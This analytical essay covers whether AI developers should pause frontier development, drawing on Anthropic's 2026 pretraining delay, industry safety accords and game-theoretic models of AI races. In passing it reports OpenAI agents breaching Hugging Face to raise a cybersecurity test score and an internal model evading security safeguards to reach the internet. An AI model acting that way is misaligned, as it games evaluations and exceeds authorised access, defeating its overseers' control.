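GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when required, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone, which Williams and Freund prefer because it is honest.

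Roger Dearnaley offers a numerical defence in the comments on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He supposes that there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. Under those assumptions, Anthropic stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 points.

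This assumes that nobody follows Anthropic's example. Suppose instead that a pause might persuade every developer to stop and work on safety, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Pausing is then better if it has more than a 57% chance of persuading them. If Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals, with a 65% chance of a good outcome instead of 80%, a 14% chance of persuading them is enough. The case for not pausing therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than other developers, which any company would be inclined to exaggerate.

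Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic could have moved others to act, because it would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that people would react as strongly to a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then justified a launch anyway. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they consider the change a smaller loss than it seemed.

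Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should work harder for a collective solution, and that Anthropic lobbied for regulation less than its own reasoning called for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, had said that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made a promise short of an open-ended pause, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, which would have been fairly cheap whatever its rivals did.

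### From a petition to an accord

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatories and notes that they wanted to make a coordinated slowdown possible later, but were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

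The government was already suspending or delaying individual models, but unpredictably. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration had published few rules for these decisions.

That summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify.

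A week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) announced that he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face breach might, within 6–12 months, be able to take over much of the internet.

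Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only the first:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

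The first step makes the second easier, because a company that agrees to a limit wants to know that its rivals are keeping to it. The first step alone does not slow anything down. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support. Competition law normally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence", but it was not an agreement to slow down. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

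Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. A company that breaks it therefore faces bad publicity but no legal penalty. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like this may make development more careful, but it does not stop the least careful developer from setting the pace for the others.

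### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend, and to protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects that include alignment work. Anthropic continued to sell its existing products.

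Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay. It is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers, whom he puts 6–12 months behind at most. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in twelve at the earlier pace. But the delay would probably set Anthropic back less than that, because it can keep improving the models it has already pretrained.

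Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, ABC News reports, so investors did not seem to object. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons.

The essay's second, smaller promise is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance.

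A two-week wait matters little while each generation of models takes months. It adds 12% to a generation that takes 120 days, but if AI cuts that to 30 days, the wait adds 47%. Even if training took no time, Anthropic could go through at most 26 generations a year in which each model helped to build the next. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is when people would most need the time. However, researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and that model may be nearly as good.

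### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such steps through a "race to the top". In this race, recruits tell the companies they turned down what drew them to Anthropic. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure, he writes. The approach works best for the company in the lead, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then copy the speed as well as the safeguards. He believes the safeguards are inadequate even at Anthropic, which would make this a bad trade. He likes the recruiting mechanism but warns that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

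Many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, which is the clearest example of copying. But developers can also copy each other's exceptions. OpenAI added its adjustment clause six months after Anthropic had widened its own exception for careless rivals. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's change led to OpenAI's, but GovAI worries that companies will treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

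There is weaker evidence that the idea of outside evaluators is spreading. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards in September, and the White House accord included independent audits later that month. Anthropic may not deserve the credit, because the Hugging Face breach had given every developer a reason to welcome outside checks. Supporting audits is also much easier than giving an outsider the same access as an employee.

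OpenAI delayed training before Anthropic's November delay, so it cannot have been copying Anthropic. In September one of OpenAI's internal models got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, Lotz reports, and the company temporarily stopped training its most powerful models. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The danger inside the company was evidently reason enough to pause, without another firm's example or a promise that rivals would do the same.

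Later on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also proposed requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. This brings the two companies' positions closer, but OpenAI proposed shared standards and did not promise to follow them alone.

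It would be better evidence of a race to the top if a rival introduced its own waiting period before using new models for research. The practice is unusual and delays the use of new models, so a company would be unlikely to think of it independently a few months after Anthropic did. By early December, rivals had had only a few days to respond.

### Who could catch a broken promise

| Promise | What would break it | Who could tell |
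|---|---|---|
| Risk Report every three to six months | No report for seven months | Anyone |
| No pretraining of the next model before January | A large training run in December | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| 14-day wait | Using a new model for capabilities research on day 5 | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead | Carrying on despite the lead | Hardly anyone, since it depends on rivals' unreleased models |
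| White House accord | Weak controls or a superficial audit | Auditors and boards |

The November delay is hard to check, even for someone who can see that no training is taking place, because outsiders had no public schedule to compare it with. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. This is plausible, since Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously and rules out agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But employees who own shares also have a reason to keep quiet.

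Evaluators with access to internal plans could settle the question. METR's review is an encouraging precedent. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff, and METR then published a finding that was awkward for a company about to call for a slowdown. Without such access, the public has to rely on what the company discloses. Amodei says Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

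The appendix on competitors would be difficult to enforce even with evaluators at Anthropic, because they can't see inside its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. The definition of a highly capable model also leaves room for judgement, and Anthropic's leaders could probably defend either answer on whether a model meets it. METR's finding that progress had doubled in a year sounds close to the threshold of two years' progress in one, but the threshold uses the pace of 2018–2024 as its baseline, and METR attributed much, but not all, of the increase to AI.

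### What a condition gains and loses

A conditional commitment gives rivals a reason to hold back. Suppose a rival gains 10 if both firms keep racing, 20 if both pause, and 30 if it races while the careful firm pauses. If the careful firm has promised to pause whatever happens, the rival does best by racing, since it gains 30 instead of 20. If the careful firm pauses only for as long as its rival does, the rival gains 20 by pausing and 10 by racing, so it does best by pausing too.

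This works only if the careful firm can see what the rival is doing and respond quickly. If the rival can train in secret for six months, it gets much of the 30 anyway, so having evaluators at every company is more valuable than having them at only one.

A conditional promise also makes it easy to do nothing. Two companies can each promise to pause if the other does, and both can keep racing without breaking their word. A company that never pauses also never sends the costly signal of danger that Williams and Freund thought might prompt governments to act. An unconditional promise avoids these problems, but if rivals ignore it, the company has to choose between falling further behind and breaking its word, as Anthropic feared.

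A company can limit that loss by pausing unconditionally for a short time and offering to extend the pause if others join. Anthropic's delay is close to this, since it did not depend on what rivals did and the company loses about six weeks if they all ignore it. But Amodei said he would extend the delay if Anthropic's safety work is not good enough by January. He did not offer to extend it if OpenAI or Google also stops, so neither company can get a longer pause from Anthropic by joining.

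## What models of an AI race say about one developer slowing

The exit formula can't show whether a pause by one developer, like Anthropic's six-week delay, makes anyone safer, because it doesn't cover a catastrophe that harms all competitors at once. The danger of such a catastrophe gives each developer a selfish reason to want the others to be careful.

Unlike a retail market, an AI race might also give the winner a permanent lead, because a company that builds an AI better than human scientists could use it to build the next one. A shop that starts selling cigarettes again after a year will recover many of its customers.

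### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began the formal study of AI races. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

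A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster reduces every team's payoff to 0, whoever caused it. At e = 1, losing to a rival is therefore as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where μ is the importance of capability relative to safety and e is how much each team minds losing. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

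Now suppose one of the two hostile teams takes full precautions anyway, while the other stays at 0.5. The careful team wins only when it is far more capable, which happens in one race in eight. The less careful team wins the rest, so the risk falls only from 50% to about 44%.

### Three equal developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies a similar race during what Gan calls the takeoff period. This period starts when an AI automates the engineering work of AI research and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

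| Symbol | Meaning | Value when three developers race |
|---|---|---|
| x | Share of a developer's computing power spent on making models more capable | 50% |
| T(x) | Arrival date, in months from the start of the takeoff period | 18 |
| H(x) | Total hazard over the period if every developer chooses x | 1.39 |
| V | Fall in H from one more month of delay | 0.083, or 8.3% a month |
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
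| r | Loss in the value of a payoff for each month it comes later | 0.25% |
| κ | Effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning the prize | 0.075 |
| π | The prize's share of the industry's total value | 0.5 |

Each developer first chooses its research share, x. Safety research gets a fixed 5% of computing power, and customers get the rest. The research share determines the arrival date, but halving x from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only four months, from 18 to 22, because computing power doubles every six months and a slower developer has more of it in the later stages.

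The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A total hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, so a total hazard of 1.39 gives 75%. Each developer contributes H(x)/N, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stood to gain. Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime, and a year's delay cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. Delay also means spending longer at each dangerous stage, but at these settings the gain in safety is larger.

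Finally, the developers compete for a prize that only one of them can win. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

A developer that arrives a month earlier adds V/N to the hazard. It counts the danger to itself but ignores the same danger to its rivals. In return it gains r from being paid sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain, and multiplying both sides by N gives:

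V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, the right side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Each developer accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the total hazard by more than 0.083. Under a common rule they all slow together, so nobody's odds change and the whole hazard counts. The condition becomes V = r, and another month of delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the total hazard by more than 0.0025. The developers would cut research to 0.06% of computing power and take 69 months, with a 6% risk of catastrophe.

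The next table shows what happens if only one of the three slows down.

| Careful developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three adopt its share | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the careful developer almost stops. Its rivals cut research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is 27% of the 69-point drop under a common rule (26% if calculated from the rounded figures).

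Most of this reduction follows from the assumption that each developer creates a third of the danger. If the careful developer's third almost disappears and its rivals change nothing, the risk drops to about 61%. The rivals' response lowers it by only four more points. They slow down because each now expects to win the prize about half the time instead of a third of the time, so a further head start would raise its expected winnings by a smaller proportion.

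Even this modest response isn't guaranteed. When one of three developers slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer will own regardless of who wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's baseline, it is worth exactly three times as much.

### More rivals

Adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, two racing developers would devote 11% of their computing power to research and face a 53% risk. Four would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that the total danger stays the same and is divided among the developers, however many there are. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, the share of computing power used for research can fall as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

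*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. In this model, firms in a large enough market race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts those resources towards speed.

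Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower the risk rather than raise it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than taking risks. The winner is then more likely to be a team good enough to win without cutting corners.

### When both firms would rather slow down

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the common description of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner too. If that danger makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint, but falling behind is still the worst outcome, each side does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races.

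*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, shows when each of these situations arises. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance and can change speed at any time. The level of capability that people can handle safely also rises, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above that level. Firms that "pace" try to stay together at the safe level, while firms that race always go at full speed.

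Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 2% and lowers its rival's by 1%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, each one's profit grows 0.5 percentage points a month faster than if both pace. The outcome depends on the hazard they face once they go beyond the safe level:

- **Below 0.5% a month**, the extra profit outweighs the danger, so the firms race.
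- **Between 0.5% and 1%**, both would rather pace, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. Either outcome can last.
- **Above 1%**, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger it avoids is worth more than the 1% a month of growth it gives up. Pacing can last and permanent racing can't.

In the middle range, a leader can't bring about pacing just by slowing down. In one example from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a leader that paces until a racing rival catches up gets a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had raced. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, seem to think they are in this range. *Racing to Ruin* reports that Hassabis was asked in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added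 that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about high risks, and concludes that competitors may race however large the catastrophe would be. If a rival will go ahead anyway, a developer suffers the catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so the size of the loss needn't affect its decision. The disagreement depends on whether one firm's restraint can reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model only the more advanced firm creates danger, so a leader that slows reduces the risk until its rival catches up. A firm that is level with a racing rival, or behind it, can't reduce the risk by slowing. In Gan's model such a firm can, because every developer adds its own third of the risk.

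### Progress that rivals can't see

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models. Fudenberg and Koh's September paper adds a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. If the lag is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

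The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. Suppose the firms in the example above value profit 3% less for each month they wait for it. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if the hazard is 0.6% a month, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is under about nine months. At 0.75%, the limit is about 27 months. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the lag.

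*Racing to Ruin* studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm learns of the other's stop too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. They may also do so, however quickly they would learn of a stop, if each thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can do harm, because each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

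*Racing to the Precipice* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. With two hostile teams and μ at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if everyone knows everyone's capability, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. But those teams choose their safety levels once and at the same time, so they can't use what they know to reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, which is closer to how AI developers behave.

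### A leader with time to spare

A developer with a clear lead can reduce the risk far more by slowing alone than one without a lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to two countries, one six months behind the other. If both race, the risk of a catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research computers to safety work, the risk falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. The leader's pause therefore achieves about 96% of the reduction from a mutual pause (51 of 53 percentage points). For one of three equal developers, the corresponding share is 27%.

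In the race, the leader's own AI accounts for 67 of the 80 points, so the leader controls most of the danger. At first, about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The leader can restart just before the follower overtakes it, with an extra year of safety research and four times the computing power. By contrast, if three developers are level, one that slows falls behind immediately.

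The two results also involve different kinds of restraint. The leading country stops for a year and then returns to full speed, while the careful developer stays slow for the whole takeoff period. If the leading country instead kept to a constant slow pace, the risk would be 57% at the best such pace.

Slowing late can be worse than not slowing at all. A cap on the leader's monthly hazard makes the leader slow down when its models are most capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. The risk then rises from 80% to 97%.

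A lead is also worth less against a rival that does its own research. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and learned nothing from the leader, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. By the same formula, a developer three months ahead of an equally equipped rival could stop for about two and a half months before losing its lead, which is enough time for a six-week delay but not a year's pause.

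The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. The risk falls to 7% after 24 months, while a leader that paused alone would have to restart by month 12 or be overtaken. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, and one that cheats after two years needs less than six. With payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, both countries would find the agreement worth its monitoring costs for about 19 months. Halving those costs would extend this period to about 32 months, and doubling them would prevent an agreement from the start.

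Stafford and Trager (2022) study bargains in which the country behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Their work suggests that when being ahead is very valuable, the two countries avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

### What changes with the assumptions

Gan's figures of 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he calls his numbers illustrative. He also chose κ so that three racing developers would spend 50% of their computing power on research, so the model can't show that real developers spend that much of it on research.

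The gap in risk between racing and a common rule remains in most of Gan's checks. When he varied the takeoff period from 9 to 36 months and kept κ fixed, the risk was 66–79% under racing and 4–10% under a common rule. When he lowered the risk at full speed to 25%, a common rule still reduced it to about 4%.

If the assumed hazard is below about 12%, however, no value of κ makes developers choose the 50% share, because they want to arrive sooner and disregard rivals' losses, which is already enough to make them choose more than that. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5–10%. Those estimates aren't for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but they show that the assumed hazard is open to dispute. The results also depend on the prize. With κ fixed, halving the prize's share of the industry's value cuts research from 50% to about 8% and the racing risk from 75% to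 49%.

Gan gives the 27% for his baseline only, but a rough check suggests it would not change much with a lower hazard. With a 25% risk at full speed, the risk falls to about 18.5% if one developer slows to the common-rule pace and its rivals don't respond. This reduction is roughly 31% of what the common rule would achieve. The share stays near a third because each of the model's three developers creates a third of the danger. A developer much more careful than its rivals would create less than a third, and so would achieve less by slowing.

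Fixing safety research at 5% is another strong assumption. When Gan instead makes all three developers devote 25% to safety, they respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. His developers also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, although doing less research leaves a developer more computing power to serve them. Counting that income could reduce what a developer loses by holding back, unless its customers left for better models. Because each developer chooses one research share and keeps it, none can offer to slow down if the others do.

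Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges follow mathematically from the model, so they don't depend on a particular forecast. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But the model has only two firms, and they care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about the public's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

The 29% risk when only the leading country pauses is the result most sensitive to the model's assumptions. With a 36-month takeoff period, that risk rises to 49%, still far below the 87% from racing. The result depends more on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period, for example because its AI can prevent a disaster elsewhere. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. That 94% would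 fall to 47% if the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety.
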